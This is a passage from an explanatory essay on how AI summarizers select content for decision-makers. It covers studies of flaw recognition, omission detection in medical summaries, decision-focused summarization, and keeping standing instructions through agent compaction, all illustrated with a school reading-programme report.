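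More capable models do better at this. Claude Opus 5 got 77.9% of the pairs right in both orders. But a summarizer sees only one version of a report. When Opus 5 scored the versions separately, it gave the sound one the higher score 68.8% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Ebadian and colleagues had removed the easiest pairs and estimate that about 14% of the rest were not valid tests, so these scores are probably somewhat too low.

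Different instructions can also help. On a harder set of pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both improved when told that one version had a flaw, and improved again when told the type of flaw. An official can't name the type without already suspecting it, but could ask a summarizer to look for flaws.

A model can leave out something urgent because nobody asked about it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes radiology cases in which the request was about a nodule but the case also included a life-threatening finding. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed the requested work 88% of the time but omitted the dangerous finding 80% of the time. Models could report such findings when the instruction was open-ended, so this is a failure of reporting, and the obvious remedy is a better instruction.

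A model can also record a flaw in its notes and then leave it out of its final text. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested an agent that keeps a log of evidence while it reviews a paper. The agent found only 27% of the planted errors, and some of the errors counted as missed were in its log but not in its review. A summarizer could avoid this by checking its draft against its notes.

So recognition depends mostly on the model and reporting mostly on the instruction, but the two overlap. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found:

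| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short request, the choice of model changed the score by about 50 percentage points. But the detailed instructions raised Gemini's score by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning.

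The instructions seem to have changed how models searched, as well as what they reported. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run calculations. Given the short request, which did not prompt it to run any, it read each astrophysics paper and replied. Given the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 substantial scripts to check the papers' numbers and mathematics, and its score rose from 28.8% to 61.0%.

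### A dilemma for summaries

It may seem that a reviewer shouldn't rely on summaries. A summarizer that can find the decisive flaw could just give the reader a verdict, so its summary seems unnecessary, while a summary from one that can't find the flaw seems unsafe.

The claim that a capable summarizer makes the summary unnecessary is the weaker half of this dilemma, because the official still has to know what the programme is and what it costs. The summarizer also may not know how large a gain the district needs.

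Someone also has to check that an alleged flaw is real. When authors tried PAT on papers they were about to submit, more than 90% found it helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at another said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, most systems had a low rate of false alarms overall. But 30% of the mathematical errors that leading systems reported in unaltered astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those in machine learning papers.

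Recognizing only some flaws still helps. The claim that an imperfect summarizer is unsafe is more convincing, but it ignores this benefit. With the earlier payoffs, where 10% of reports are unsound and accepting an unsound one loses 50, an official who accepts every report averages 4. If the summary names 32.4% of the flaws and the official rejects those reports, the average rises to 9 − 0.1 × 0.676 × 50 = 5.62. A perfect summarizer would raise it to 9.

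False alarms reduce this benefit. An official who rejects every report with an alleged flaw gains nothing if the summarizer wrongly flags 18% of sound reports. If the official can investigate instead, at a cost of 6, the benefit lasts until the false alarm rate reaches about 26%.

An imperfect summary becomes dangerous when the official takes a lack of criticism as approval. When summaries include only a third of flaws, a lack of criticism lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 7%, and it may not lower the chance of a flaw like the missing comparison at all.

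A summarizer can also pass on a doubt without settling it. Nothing in the reading report shows that the assumption about missing scores is wrong, since the absent pupils' September scores and attendance resembled everyone else's. But a summarizer could still write, "The 6-point gain leaves out 250 pupils, who are assumed to have improved as much as the rest." The official could then phone a few schools and ask about the pupils who missed the test.

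A test of causal claims about climate policy gives this idea some support. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), a system using GPT-4o caught 86% to 91% of the flaws visible in the text, but only 45% of the flaws that were omissions. When it missed an omission, it answered "unknown" instead of approving the study. The test counts that answer as a failure, but it would still give an official a reason to ask questions.

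Doubts are useful only if they distinguish weak reports from sound ones. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model, flagged "clear errors" in almost every article it read. Telling models to be stricter can have a similar effect. In *SoundnessBench*, models given an aggressive prompt rejected about 64% of sound proposals on average. Users of Nguyen and colleagues' public review system complained mostly about false alarms and trivial criticisms. If a summary casts doubt on every assumption in a report, the official cannot tell which one to investigate.

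Finally, the reader may know things that the summarizer doesn't. A teacher who knows that struggling pupils often stay home on test days might immediately see the problem with the missing scores. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, LLMs tended to name the same limitations of a paper, while experts named different, complementary ones. Showing a summary to another expert may therefore add more than asking another model, although Litvak's pooled results show that models can complement each other too.

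This is the best argument for keeping details whose importance the summarizer can't judge, but it holds only if those details reach someone who can judge it. The teacher could not have helped with the summary the official received, because it didn't mention that scores were missing.

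## Choosing content by its effect on the decision

A summarizer can select content by its decisiveness rather than its salience, including a sentence if it would change what the official does. Several research groups have built systems that come close to this. Each system needs a way to tell which sentences would change the decision, and the systems differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from.

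### Predicting the decision first

Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, use a trained model as a stand-in for the reader. Their method, DecSum, works like this:

1. Train a model on past documents with known outcomes, so that it can predict the outcome from the full text.
2. Have the model make a prediction from the full text of a new document.
3. Build the summary one sentence at a time, adding whichever sentence gives the lowest loss (a penalty score).

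The loss is a weighted sum of three terms, where *f* is the model's prediction:

- **Faithfulness:** log |*f*(summary) − *f*(full text)|. This is low if the model predicts nearly the same outcome from the summary as from the whole document.
- **Representativeness:** the model also makes a prediction from each sentence alone. This term is the log of the distance between the spread of those predictions for the summary's sentences and the spread for all the sentences in the document.
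- **Non-redundancy:** for each sentence in the summary, take its similarity to the most similar other sentence there, and add these up.

Hsu and Tan tested DecSum on restaurants from the review site Yelp. The model read a restaurant's first ten reviews and predicted its average rating after 50. The summaries were just over 50 tokens long, about 3% of the length of the reviews. In this table, the errors are average squared differences in stars, and the last column shows how well people did with the same summaries:

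| Summary | Error against full-text prediction | Error against later rating | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecSum | 0.0005 | 0.136 | 54.7% |
| PreSumm (text only) | 0.339 | 0.478 | 49.7% |
| BART (text only) | 0.368 | 0.502 | not tested |
| Random sentences | 0.356 | 0.475 | 50.7% |

Taking square roots gives a typical gap of about 0.02 stars between the full-text prediction and predictions from DecSum's summaries, compared with about 0.6 stars for the other summaries. This result is less impressive than it looks, because DecSum chooses sentences to match a full-text prediction that has already been computed, and the evaluation uses the same model to measure the match.

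The human test is more independent. People saw summaries for two restaurants in the same city whose first ten reviews had the same average, and guessed which would have the higher rating after 50 reviews. The true difference was always at least one star. People did better than chance only with DecSum's summaries (p = 0.017). But with 600 guesses per method, DecSum's four-point lead over random sentences could be due to chance. Given DecSum's summaries, the model picked the right restaurant in 85.5% of the same pairs, so the summaries contained a lot of information that people couldn't use.

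For one pair of restaurants, PreSumm selected only positive sentences about a branch of the pancake chain IHOP, while DecSum included a negative one that helped people see that the other restaurant would end up with the higher rating.

### DecSum and the reading report

Suppose the district trains a model on old reports about school programmes, each paired with whether the programme later raised scores. For a new report, the model predicts the chance that the programme works.

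If this prediction is the same with and without the sentence about missing scores, DecSum can omit the sentence without penalty. That could easily happen, because plenty of sound reports also assume that scores are missing at random, so the phrase is weak evidence of whether a programme works. If the district trained the model on past officials' verdicts instead of results, the model's predictions would also reproduce those officials' oversights.

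Now suppose the sentence does change the model's prediction. The model predicts a 70% chance from the full report, but 90% from a summary without the sentence. Adding the sentence lowers the prediction from the summary to 72%, which reduces the faithfulness error from 20 points to 2.

The representativeness term pushes the other way. Imagine that the other 599 statements all give the same prediction when read alone, and only the one about missing scores gives a lower one. It makes up 1/600 of the report but would make up 1/30 of the summary. Including it therefore makes the distance between the two spreads 19 times as large:

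(1/30 − 1/600) ÷ (1/600) = 19

Both terms are logarithms, so with equal weights the factor of 19 outweighs the factor of ten, and DecSum leaves the sentence out. In a real report the other predictions would vary and the penalty would be smaller, but the term that imposes it would still favour summaries with a typical mix of sentences. This can help a dissenting view shared by a fifth of the sentences, as with the restaurant reviews, but it works against a doubt that appears once in 600 statements.

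An official worried about flaws could drop this term. In Hsu and Tan's test, the match with the full-text prediction was slightly better without it (0.0002).

Even without the term, DecSum only requires a summary to produce the right number. If a sentence about the burst pipe also lowers the prediction to 72%, DecSum does not favor the one about missing scores over it. The official would then have about the right amount of doubt for the wrong reason, and might follow up on the pipe instead of the scores.

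DecSum only copies sentences, so it can't report the other two flaws. A good model might well give low predictions to reports with no comparison group. In that case, the prediction would be more useful to the official than any sentence DecSum could choose.

### Preserving a decision and getting it right

In a more recent study, *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions instead of training a predictor. They had GPT-5.4-mini summarize 300 sections of quarterly reports from large American companies, cutting them to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether each text supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company.

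Reading the summary instead of the full section changed the judgement for 31.5% of the sections. Some of this was noise, since rereading the full section changed the judgement for 7.0%. The rate fell to 21.2% when the summarizer was prompted to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting signals needed to interpret each point. For transcripts of investor calls, it fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could be chance.

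Lee and colleagues also found that caveats and other context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the ordinary summaries. Where a summary had changed the judgement, putting the missing context back restored the original judgement 37% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% for adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts. So the summarizer was dropping a kind of content that mattered more than average, at a compression ratio close to the official one. However, most of the changed judgements stayed changed even with the context restored, and the judges were models, not investors.

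This way of scoring has a serious limitation for anyone reviewing flawed work, because it counts a summary as good if it leads to the same decision as the full text. Someone who reads all 600 statements of the reading report and misses the flaws will buy the programme. Someone who reads the official's summary will buy it too, so the summary gets a perfect score.

Training a summarizer on real outcomes avoids the problem. In *RASPER*, Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to summarize hospital discharge notes, rewarding it when its summaries helped another model predict outcomes such as readmission. They scored the predictions by how often the model ranked a readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted, so guessing would give 0.5. On two databases, the scores were 0.704 and 0.725 with RASPER's summaries, and 0.689 and 0.708 with ordinary summaries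 by GPT-5.4 mini.

The gain is small, perhaps because ordinary summaries already contain most of what predicts the outcome for a typical patient. In *DistillNote* (2025), summaries that cut notes by 36% to 79% lowered scores for predicting heart failure by only 1.2% to 4.0%. This result is reassuring for typical patients but is weak evidence about unusual ones. If a detail changes the right decision for one patient in 500, a summarizer that always drops it loses almost no average accuracy, so training on average accuracy does little to correct the omission.

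### Two ways to define an important omission

Medical researchers face the same choice when they check summaries for missing facts. A summary should leave out most of the record, so a checker needs a rule for deciding which omissions matter. Two systems use very different rules.

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MED-OMIT*, judge a missing fact by its effect on the diagnosis. An LLM lists the facts in a doctor-patient conversation and marks those missing from the summary. It also lists up to ten conditions the patient might have. Then it rates how much each fact matters to that list, with a weight of 1 for critical facts, 0.5 for important ones and 0.1 for the rest.

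A second score protects facts that have no substitute. For each possible condition, the LLM groups the facts for and against it by the medical mechanism they point to. A fact in a group of four scores 1/4, and a fact alone in its group scores 1. Each fact's final weight is the higher of its first rating and this score.

In one example, a 49-year-old woman complains of fatigue and dizziness. The summary leaves out her low haemoglobin, which gets a weight of 1, and her recent trip to Vermont, which gets 0.1. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could be critical if her doctor suspected Lyme disease.

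GPT-4's summaries left out an average of 3.72 facts, with a total weight of 2.41, while Llama 2's left out 9.82, with a total weight of 6.45. Three doctors agreed with 80% of the system's decisions about whether a fact was missing and with 89.3% of its importance ratings. The agreement on importance is probably too high, because the doctors saw the system's rating before deciding whether to change it. For GPT-4's summaries, the total weight of the omissions had essentially no correlation with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, so ROUGE scores would not have revealed which summaries left out the most important facts.

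The second system, OmitEHR, scores a missing sentence by the probability that a clinician would have included it. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital admissions that clinicians had already summarised. An LLM labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes by whether the clinician's summary reflected it, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels. For a new patient, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences with the highest probabilities and reports those that the AI summary doesn't cover.

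Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 when GPT-5-mini rated the sentences instead. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 with OmitEHR and 0.68 with GPT-5-mini. OmitEHR costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

So past practice is a useful guide to what matters, at least in hospitals, where people write summaries knowing that a colleague will rely on them. But the comparison doesn't show that past practice is a better guide than effect on the decision, because GPT-5-mini also had to estimate what a physician would include. Lin and colleagues also measured how many of the reported omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the system missed.

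OmitEHR learns salience in the sense used here, with clinicians as the summarizers. Its training data was labelled under instructions that a passage can be "clinically true and important yet be 0" if it supports no claim in the clinician's summary. If clinicians regularly leave out something important, the model learns that it doesn't belong in a summary, and the checker then misses the omission it should catch.

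A model trained on old summaries of school trials would be a bad fit for the reading report. Those summaries would mostly leave out assumptions about missing data, so the model would rank the report's assumption low. It would probably do much better with the cost per pupil.

MED-OMIT's approach suits the problem better. With most methods in this field, repeating a point makes it look more important, but MED-OMIT's second score has the advantage of giving repeated statements lower scores. Twelve statements of the average gain would share one group and score 1/12 each, while a doubt that appears once could score 1.

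However, the doubt has to belong to a group. Instead of possible conditions, the summarizer would list possible explanations for the 6 points, such as "the programme worked", "the children were a year older" and "the pupils who did badly missed the test". If the last one is on the list, the sentence about missing scores is its only support and gets full weight. If it isn't, the sentence seems as irrelevant as the trip to Vermont. The summarizer therefore still has to recognize the problem, though only as a general possibility.

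### Keeping known kinds of detail apart

Some details matter so often that a system can save all of them without judging each one. Wang and colleagues took this approach with the instructions that agents lose in compaction. They did not change the summarizer, but added a second, small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instructions to a separate list. After compaction, the system appends the list to the summary.

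The list kept 90.3% of the planted instructions in chats, 93.7% in records of tool use and 95.1% in online research, whereas summaries alone had lost nearly all of them. On multiple-choice questions about what to do next, the share of agents' answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

This works because the kind of detail is known in advance. The small model only has to determine whether an instruction such as "don't act until I tell you to" would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, not whether it will ever matter. The message itself is usually enough to determine this.

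Keeping the list of instructions separate from the summary also matters. When Wang and colleagues just told the summarizer to preserve every lasting instruction, two models kept only 24.8% and 37.6% of them in chats. The small model's task is easier because it reads one message at a time and doesn't have to weigh an instruction against everything else that might go in the summary. Later rounds of compaction also can't shorten the list, because the summarizer never rewrites it.

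The official could similarly ask for a short summary plus a separate list of every assumption, exclusion and planned step. If the report contains 25 such statements, adding them all would bring the summary to 55 statements, about 9% of the report. An ordinary summary of that length would include a randomly chosen statement 9% of the time. If the list worked as well as the one for instructions, it would include the sentence about missing scores roughly 90% of the time.

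That is optimistic, because assumptions are harder to identify than instructions. Instructions are usually phrased as commands, but a report might include a sentence like "the average gain for the 750 pupils with both scores was 6 points" without calling this an assumption or an exclusion. Wang and colleagues also told their model to discard uncertain cases and ignore background facts, which would rule out most assumptions. A list for reviewers would need to include uncertain cases, so it would be longer.

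### Which flaws fit a category

The assumption about missing scores fits well. Any reviewer of a trial would want to see statements of this kind, and the official could look through 25 of them in a few minutes. The list would put this assumption in front of someone who might know it was wrong, although the list itself would not show which assumption was wrong.

Exclusions are especially salient because they usually come with numbers. A statement such as "250 of 1,000 pupils have no June score" is easy to find and worry about.

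The summary can point out the missing comparison only if the system can read the researchers' original plan as well as the report. The system could then list each planned step next to the matching result, and the entry for the ten other schools would be blank. A blank is much easier to notice than a comparison that nobody mentions. Some blanks would be harmless, since researchers often change their plans for good reasons, but the official could ask about them.

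This approach doesn't work for most bugs, because there is no kind of sentence to collect, but a few common types leave something to record. A list of how many rows each formula used would have shown that Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet included 15 countries instead of 20. Row counts wouldn't reveal the bug in the reading report, because shifting the June scores by one row barely changes the number of scores. A list of how the program matches records between tests would reveal it, but only if somebody had thought to ask for one and the system described the code correctly.

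The hardest flaws to cover are missing checks that nobody planned. If the researchers had never thought of using other schools for comparison, their plan would have no blank entry to show the omission. A standard list of what any trial should include would still reveal a missing comparison group, because so many trials need one, but not the absence of a check that only this trial needed, such as finding out why 250 children were away on the day of the test.
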